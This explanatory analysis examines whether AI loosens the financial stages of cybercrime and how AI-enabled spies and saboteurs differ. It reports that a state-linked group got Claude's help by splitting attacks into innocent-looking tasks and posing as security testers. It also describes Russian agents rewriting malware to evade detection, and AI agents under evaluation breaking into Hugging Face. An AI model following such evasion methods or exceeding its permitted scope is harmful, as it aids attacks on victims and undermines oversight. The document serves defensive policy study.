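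Lyne and MacColl had told The Record that they doubted the idea while ordinary extortion still paid well. Processing large datasets also takes expensive computing and bandwidth. A buyer can test a stolen password by logging in, but the buyer of a stolen dataset has to trust the seller about what it contains and who else has it. AI reduces the cost of processing the data, but buyers still have to trust the seller.

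### Cybercriminals' own accounts of AI

The broadest evidence that AI has changed little comes from Hughes and colleagues. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads, started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, from their collection of forum posts. Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely.

People who could already program found AI useful, mostly as a faster way to look things up and fix errors. Beginners got little from it, because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong, and ready-made criminal scripts already met their needs. The effect was small partly because programming rarely held these businesses back.

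Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents doing the "boring" work of keeping a criminal service running, and no market for AI tools that set up servers, manage infected computers or launder money. AI helped businesses that already ran largely on software, such as websites filled with text to earn advertising money and some romance scams. It supplied more messages and pictures, but people still had to edit the output and disguise the automation.

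Most of this evidence predates the strongest models, so the researchers added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 of them. From January, they saw forum users widely adopt Claude for ordinary programming, and some use agents for dull administrative tasks. Skilled users still benefited most. Many people announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they could not make money from it, much like the hackers in the Mexican and Ethiopian cases, who broke in easily and may have earned little. The added threads end before Artex spread.

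The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, while established ransomware crews talk in private. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful method would have led to guides, tools and resellers on the open forums, as earlier ones did. But they interpret a decline in threads about AI-written articles as a sign that the technique had matured and no longer needed discussion. The lack of discussion about AI laundering tools could have the same explanation, although the forums never had an early burst of threads about them.

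### Can criminals get trust elsewhere?

Automation can make trust harder to earn. Forum users said that customers for sexual chat had grown suspicious of bots, and one advised a seller to stress that a real woman was replying and to charge more. Something similar could happen with ransoms. If any beginner can write like an experienced negotiator, the victim's advisers can't judge a group by how polished its messages are and have to rely more on its record.

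FulcrumSec is trying to build such a record. It told Reuters that it preferred publishing stolen data to selling it, because publication was a better lesson for future victims. AI helps with the publicity, including illustrated reports for journalists, but the group still has to carry out its threats and keep its promises. The Novo Nordisk case also shows that a group's promise may not protect the victim. ACS reports that the company received a separate $50 million demand for a smaller set of data at the same time. Paying FulcrumSec would not have stopped anyone else who held the company's files from publishing them.

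Criminals can also use an intermediary that others already trust. Leak Bazaar said all deals would go through the guarantor of Exploit, a long-established criminal forum. A guarantor stands between buyer and seller so that neither can easily cheat the other out of the money, but it cannot check whether the seller of an "exclusive" dataset has kept a copy. Criminals who rely on a few well-known guarantors also give police a small number of targets, and AI does not help criminals replace those guarantors.

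### Forged faces and documents

AI cannot supply a legal identity, but it can help a criminal pass an identity check, which may be all a criminal needs. North Korean workers using false names and AI have been hired for remote jobs at Western technology companies. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how they use altered photographs to create false identities, deepfake video to hide their faces in interviews, and AI assistants to hold three or four jobs at once.

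Hughes and colleagues found forum users discussing deepfaked images and video for verifying accounts, and romance scammers using AI to get past identity checks on large social networks. Banks have more reason to check carefully, because they risk losing money and being fined, while a social network loses little when it admits a fake user. A trick that works on an employer or a social network therefore may not work on a bank.

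If AI did make the later stages cheaper, criminals could open bank accounts under invented identities instead of renting some of them from money mules. When a transfer is reversed, a bank can recover the money from a real mule, but an invented customer has no other money and no address to visit, so the bank that opened the account would take the loss. That would give banks a strong reason to hold new customers' transfers for a few days or to ask them to visit a branch. AI cannot remove either obstacle, because the bank still controls an account opened with a forged face.

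AI can also save little labour in laundering itself. The Chinese-language laundering services are already very fast, and their margin probably covers mainly risk and access to accounts and cash.

### Measurements that would settle it

Each part of the disagreement would leave different traces in criminals' prices and results.

| Measurement | If AI is loosening the later stages | If trust and identity still limit criminals | What could mislead |
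|---|---|---|---|
| Payments per attack, including attacks that never reach a leak site | Rises, or holds steady as attacks multiply | Keeps falling as attacks multiply | Late discovery of payments; changes in who reports |
| Negotiations that each crew runs at once | Rises sharply | Stays near its old level | Crews that hire more people |
| Laundering fees | Fall | Hold steady or rise | Demand for cryptocurrency from people moving money out of China |
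| Price of renting a real person's bank account | Falls as forged customers replace mules | Holds steady or rises | Police action against recruiters |

Payments per attack matter most, and incident response firms are best placed to measure them. They could use their negotiation transcripts to identify cases in which criminals presented an AI-style analysis of the stolen files, then compare how often and how much those victims paid with payments by other victims. The victims compared would need to be of similar size and have similar data, because criminals probably put the most effort into the most valuable files. For laundering, investigators could track how far the price of criminal cryptocurrency falls below that of legitimate coins sold through the same brokers on the same day, which would remove much of the effect of Chinese demand.

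## Attackers who do not need the criminal market

Disrupting negotiation, money laundering and criminals' reputations can hinder only attackers who want to be paid. Spies, saboteurs and most activists skip those stages, so payment bans and frozen accounts do not affect them. AI has made hacking cheaper for them too.

### What each kind of attacker needs

| Attacker | Aim | What they need besides a way in | Money-based measures that reach them |
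|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Income | A victim who pays or a buyer for the data, and a launderer | Payment rules, freezing, damage to reputation |
| State thief | Income for a government | A launderer | Freezing |
| Spy | Information | Time inside the network before anyone notices | None |
| Saboteur | The power to cause damage at a chosen moment | Lasting access to particular machines | None |
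| Hobbyist or activist | Attention, political effect or the challenge | Often only an audience | None |

The categories of attacker overlap. North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency, and the NCSC says they also collect intelligence. Activists can serve a state's interests. POST, the British parliament's science and technology research office, reports that pro-Russian activists have regularly attacked the infrastructure of Ukraine's allies since 2022 and stole files on British air force and naval bases in October 2025. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not rely on the criminal market either, because the intruders were AI agents under evaluation.

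### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI-run spying. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

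The operators chose a target, and a framework they had built divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise more than 20 such tasks at once.

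| Part of the chain | What the spies did | Outside measures |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Claude found flaws and collected passwords | Action against brokers would have done nothing; hardening could help |
| Getting tools | Used mostly free, open-source security tools | Police had no supplier to shut down |
| Using an AI model | Opened accounts with Anthropic | Anthropic banned the accounts |
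| Spreading and copying data | Claude tested passwords and sorted data by intelligence value | Victims could separate their systems and watch for intruders |
| Payment and laundering | Did neither | Payment rules and freezing did not apply |
| Afterwards | Apparently passed the access to other teams | Anthropic notified victims, who could then remove the intruders |

Negotiation limited how many networks the hypothetical ransomware crew could use, but a spy agency doesn't negotiate with its victims. It does need analysts to read what it steals, but Claude did much of the sorting in this campaign. Cheaper hacking therefore probably increases spying more directly than it increases ransoms.

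The AI company ended the campaign by banning the spies, but a state could avoid such a ban by running an open-weight model on its own chips. The spies also had to check Claude's work, since it sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that did not work. These errors protected victims in 2025, but the models that beat AISI's hardest test range in late 2026 were evidently reliable enough to finish a whole attack.

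CSIS cautioned in 2026 that the campaign was one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, and that human operators still directed most attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One attacker, a lone French-speaking activist, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks that spring. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen AI keys and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

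### Sabotage of critical infrastructure

A saboteur may break into a power or water company and then do nothing for years. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, calls this "prepositioning", establishing a foothold now to cause disruption during a future conflict. His main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign that compromised American infrastructure. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied accusations of this kind.

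The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believes states were behind about 75% of them.

In June the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in the infrastructure's ageing technology. British intelligence uses that phrase for a probability of about 80–90%. Horne said in November that China was the state best placed to use AI in this way. The annual report he was presenting also included a separate forecast that a ransomware attack on British infrastructure using AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

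Ransomware crews usually want money, so Britain's proposed ban on ransom payments by infrastructure operators could make attacking them less attractive. It would not deter a saboteur who locked the same files without seeking a ransom.

The American warnings leave the attackers' motives open. The FBI said on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several infrastructure sectors, government and law enforcement since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests. The FBI's November alert on Artex, as republished by the news site JC Post, attributed attacks on energy, healthcare, defence and other sectors to "a variety of malicious cyber actors", and described the thefts from South Korean financial institutions as financially motivated. Some of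 the autumn's attackers wanted money, but the FBI has not published a breakdown of motives.

### What still works against spies and saboteurs

Hardening works better against attackers who want specific victims. If better security halves the hypothetical ransomware crew's success rate, the crew still enters more networks than it can use. But if a spy agency wants files from 30 named organisations and gets into six, halving its success rate leaves it with three, and it can't make up for the missing files by breaking into other organisations. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports Horne's view that the targets' own defence and resilience probably need the most action.

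Even when an organization protects its own network, spies can still look for a weaker route to its staff, such as hotel Wi-Fi. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 compromised at least three hotel guest Wi-Fi providers to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

Malware has become harder to detect. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that attackers may now be able to get round a new detection rule faster than defenders can issue one. Monitoring intruders' behaviour should remain more effective, because they still have to log in, explore and copy files, whatever the malware looks like. But counting the techniques an attacker uses may not show how dangerous the attacker is. Guru and colleagues gave the Chinese group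 from 2025 their maximum risk score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many attack techniques (30). The group stood out for how it linked the techniques together.

Some action against rented infrastructure affects spies as well as criminals. The Russian group used AI to register domains and set up disposable hosting servers. A group of Chinese-speaking operators that targeted about 50 organisations collected material through commercial proxies. Closing such services would inconvenience both groups, but a government can run its own servers or use machines it has already hacked.

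Governments can also respond with indictments, sanctions or diplomatic protests if they can show who was responsible. CSIS warns that AI weakens the evidence. Code and e-mails written by a model lack the habits and language mistakes that once pointed investigators to a particular group. However, an AI company's records can supply new evidence. Anthropic identified two of the Chinese-speaking operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. An indictment probably matters more to a student seeking such a job than to a serving intelligence officer. Anthropic would not have had these records if the group had run an open-weight model itself.

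### Police or the military?

When spies or saboteurs are already inside a network, a government may want to hack back to remove their malware or disable the servers controlling it. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examines who should do this. It defends a larger role for the police, mainly against criminals, but several of its cases involve states.

In 2021 a Chinese group known as Hafnium planted back doors on Microsoft e-mail servers, and many owners did not install the fix. The FBI obtained a warrant, had an outside expert check that its method would not disrupt the servers, removed the back doors from American machines, and told the owners afterwards. In 2022 it deleted malware from a network of infected devices called Cyclops Blink, which American authorities linked to Russian military intelligence. It has also acted against Volt Typhoon's malware on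 American devices.

A 2016 change to US court rules made such operations easier by letting one judge authorise searches of any number of devices if the suspects have hidden the devices' locations or the victims are spread over at least five judicial districts.

Military and intelligence services usually have more hackers and money than the police, and can often act faster than a court. US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, reportedly disrupted a worldwide network of infected computers before the 2020 presidential election. Carnegie still prefers the police for most criminal cases. Police need a judge's approval, generally have to explain themselves in public, and can work with victims at home in ways that the military cannot. A military attack on criminals in another country could raise tensions with its government and encourage other states to do the same.

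That argument is weaker when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, because the conflict is already between states. Carnegie accepts that police may achieve most against the most serious threats by working with other agencies. For example, the FBI could clean American machines while an intelligence service watched or disabled the servers abroad. But if the service disabled the servers, it could no longer learn from watching them.

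Critics of the police role object that warrants are meant for investigating crimes, but the FBI now uses them to disrupt hackers it never expects to prosecute. There are also no clear rules for when hacking is justified. Carnegie agrees that lawmakers should set limits.

Hackers who lose their servers often rebuild. The criminal network Emotet took almost a year to return after a 2021 takedown, while Qakbot began to reappear within months of one in 2023. A state hacking unit has a budget and staff, so it can probably return at least as fast. But an interruption hurts a saboteur more than a spy, because a saboteur needs access to the target's network when the conflict starts. If defenders remove that access the week before, the saboteur may not have time to regain it.

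### How much harm comes from attackers who want money?

The available figures count different things, but by number of incidents, states look like a larger problem than criminals in Britain. Horne has said that the NCSC handles about four nationally significant incidents a week and believes hostile governments are behind most of them. But this count gives the theft of someone's emails the same weight as an attack that closes a hospital. The NCSC is also part of an intelligence agency, so it probably hears about more spying than a police force would. Its state-linked total may also include thefts of money.

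Crime for profit dominates reported losses. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud made up 85% of the total (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). These figures count money that victims report losing, so they would not capture a spy copying a ministry's e-mail. Measures aimed at money can work well against crime for profit. According to Security Point Break (2026), the centre's recovery team dealt with $1.16 billion in attempted theft in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58%.

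These totals are a poor measure even of paid crime. The centre received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints, with reported losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI warns that many victims leave out downtime and recovery costs. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than 75 times the economic damage reported in all those complaints.

Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of espionage, and the cost of sabotage depends on events that have not happened. In an example with invented figures, a saboteur with access to a power network could cause a blackout costing $10 billion. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected cost is $100 million a year, about an eighth of what Chainalysis estimates ransomware crews received in 2025. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $2 billion a year, more than twice what the crews received. How sabotage compares with ransomware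 therefore depends heavily on the chance of a serious conflict, which cybercrime statistics do not measure.

CSIS cites a judgement from the security firm CrowdStrike that supports money-based measures. CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced attackers to gain the most from AI, and its examples, the ransomware group Akira and North Korea, both steal for money. But it reached that view before Artex and similar frameworks spread, and Anthropic's later cases suggest that lone activists now gain a great deal too.

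Stopping ransoms and freezing stolen cryptocurrency still make sense as ways to reduce extortion and theft, but the existence of spies and saboteurs is a reason to doubt that payment is the best place to stop AI-enabled attacks in general. Governments can pursue these financial measures alongside defenses against spies and saboteurs, because mostly different people carry them out. For example, an exchange's compliance staff can freeze a ransom while a power company's engineers remove spies from its network. The two efforts compete mainly for skilled investigators and government hackers, who are needed both to infiltrate groups like LockBit and to find state malware on victims' machines.
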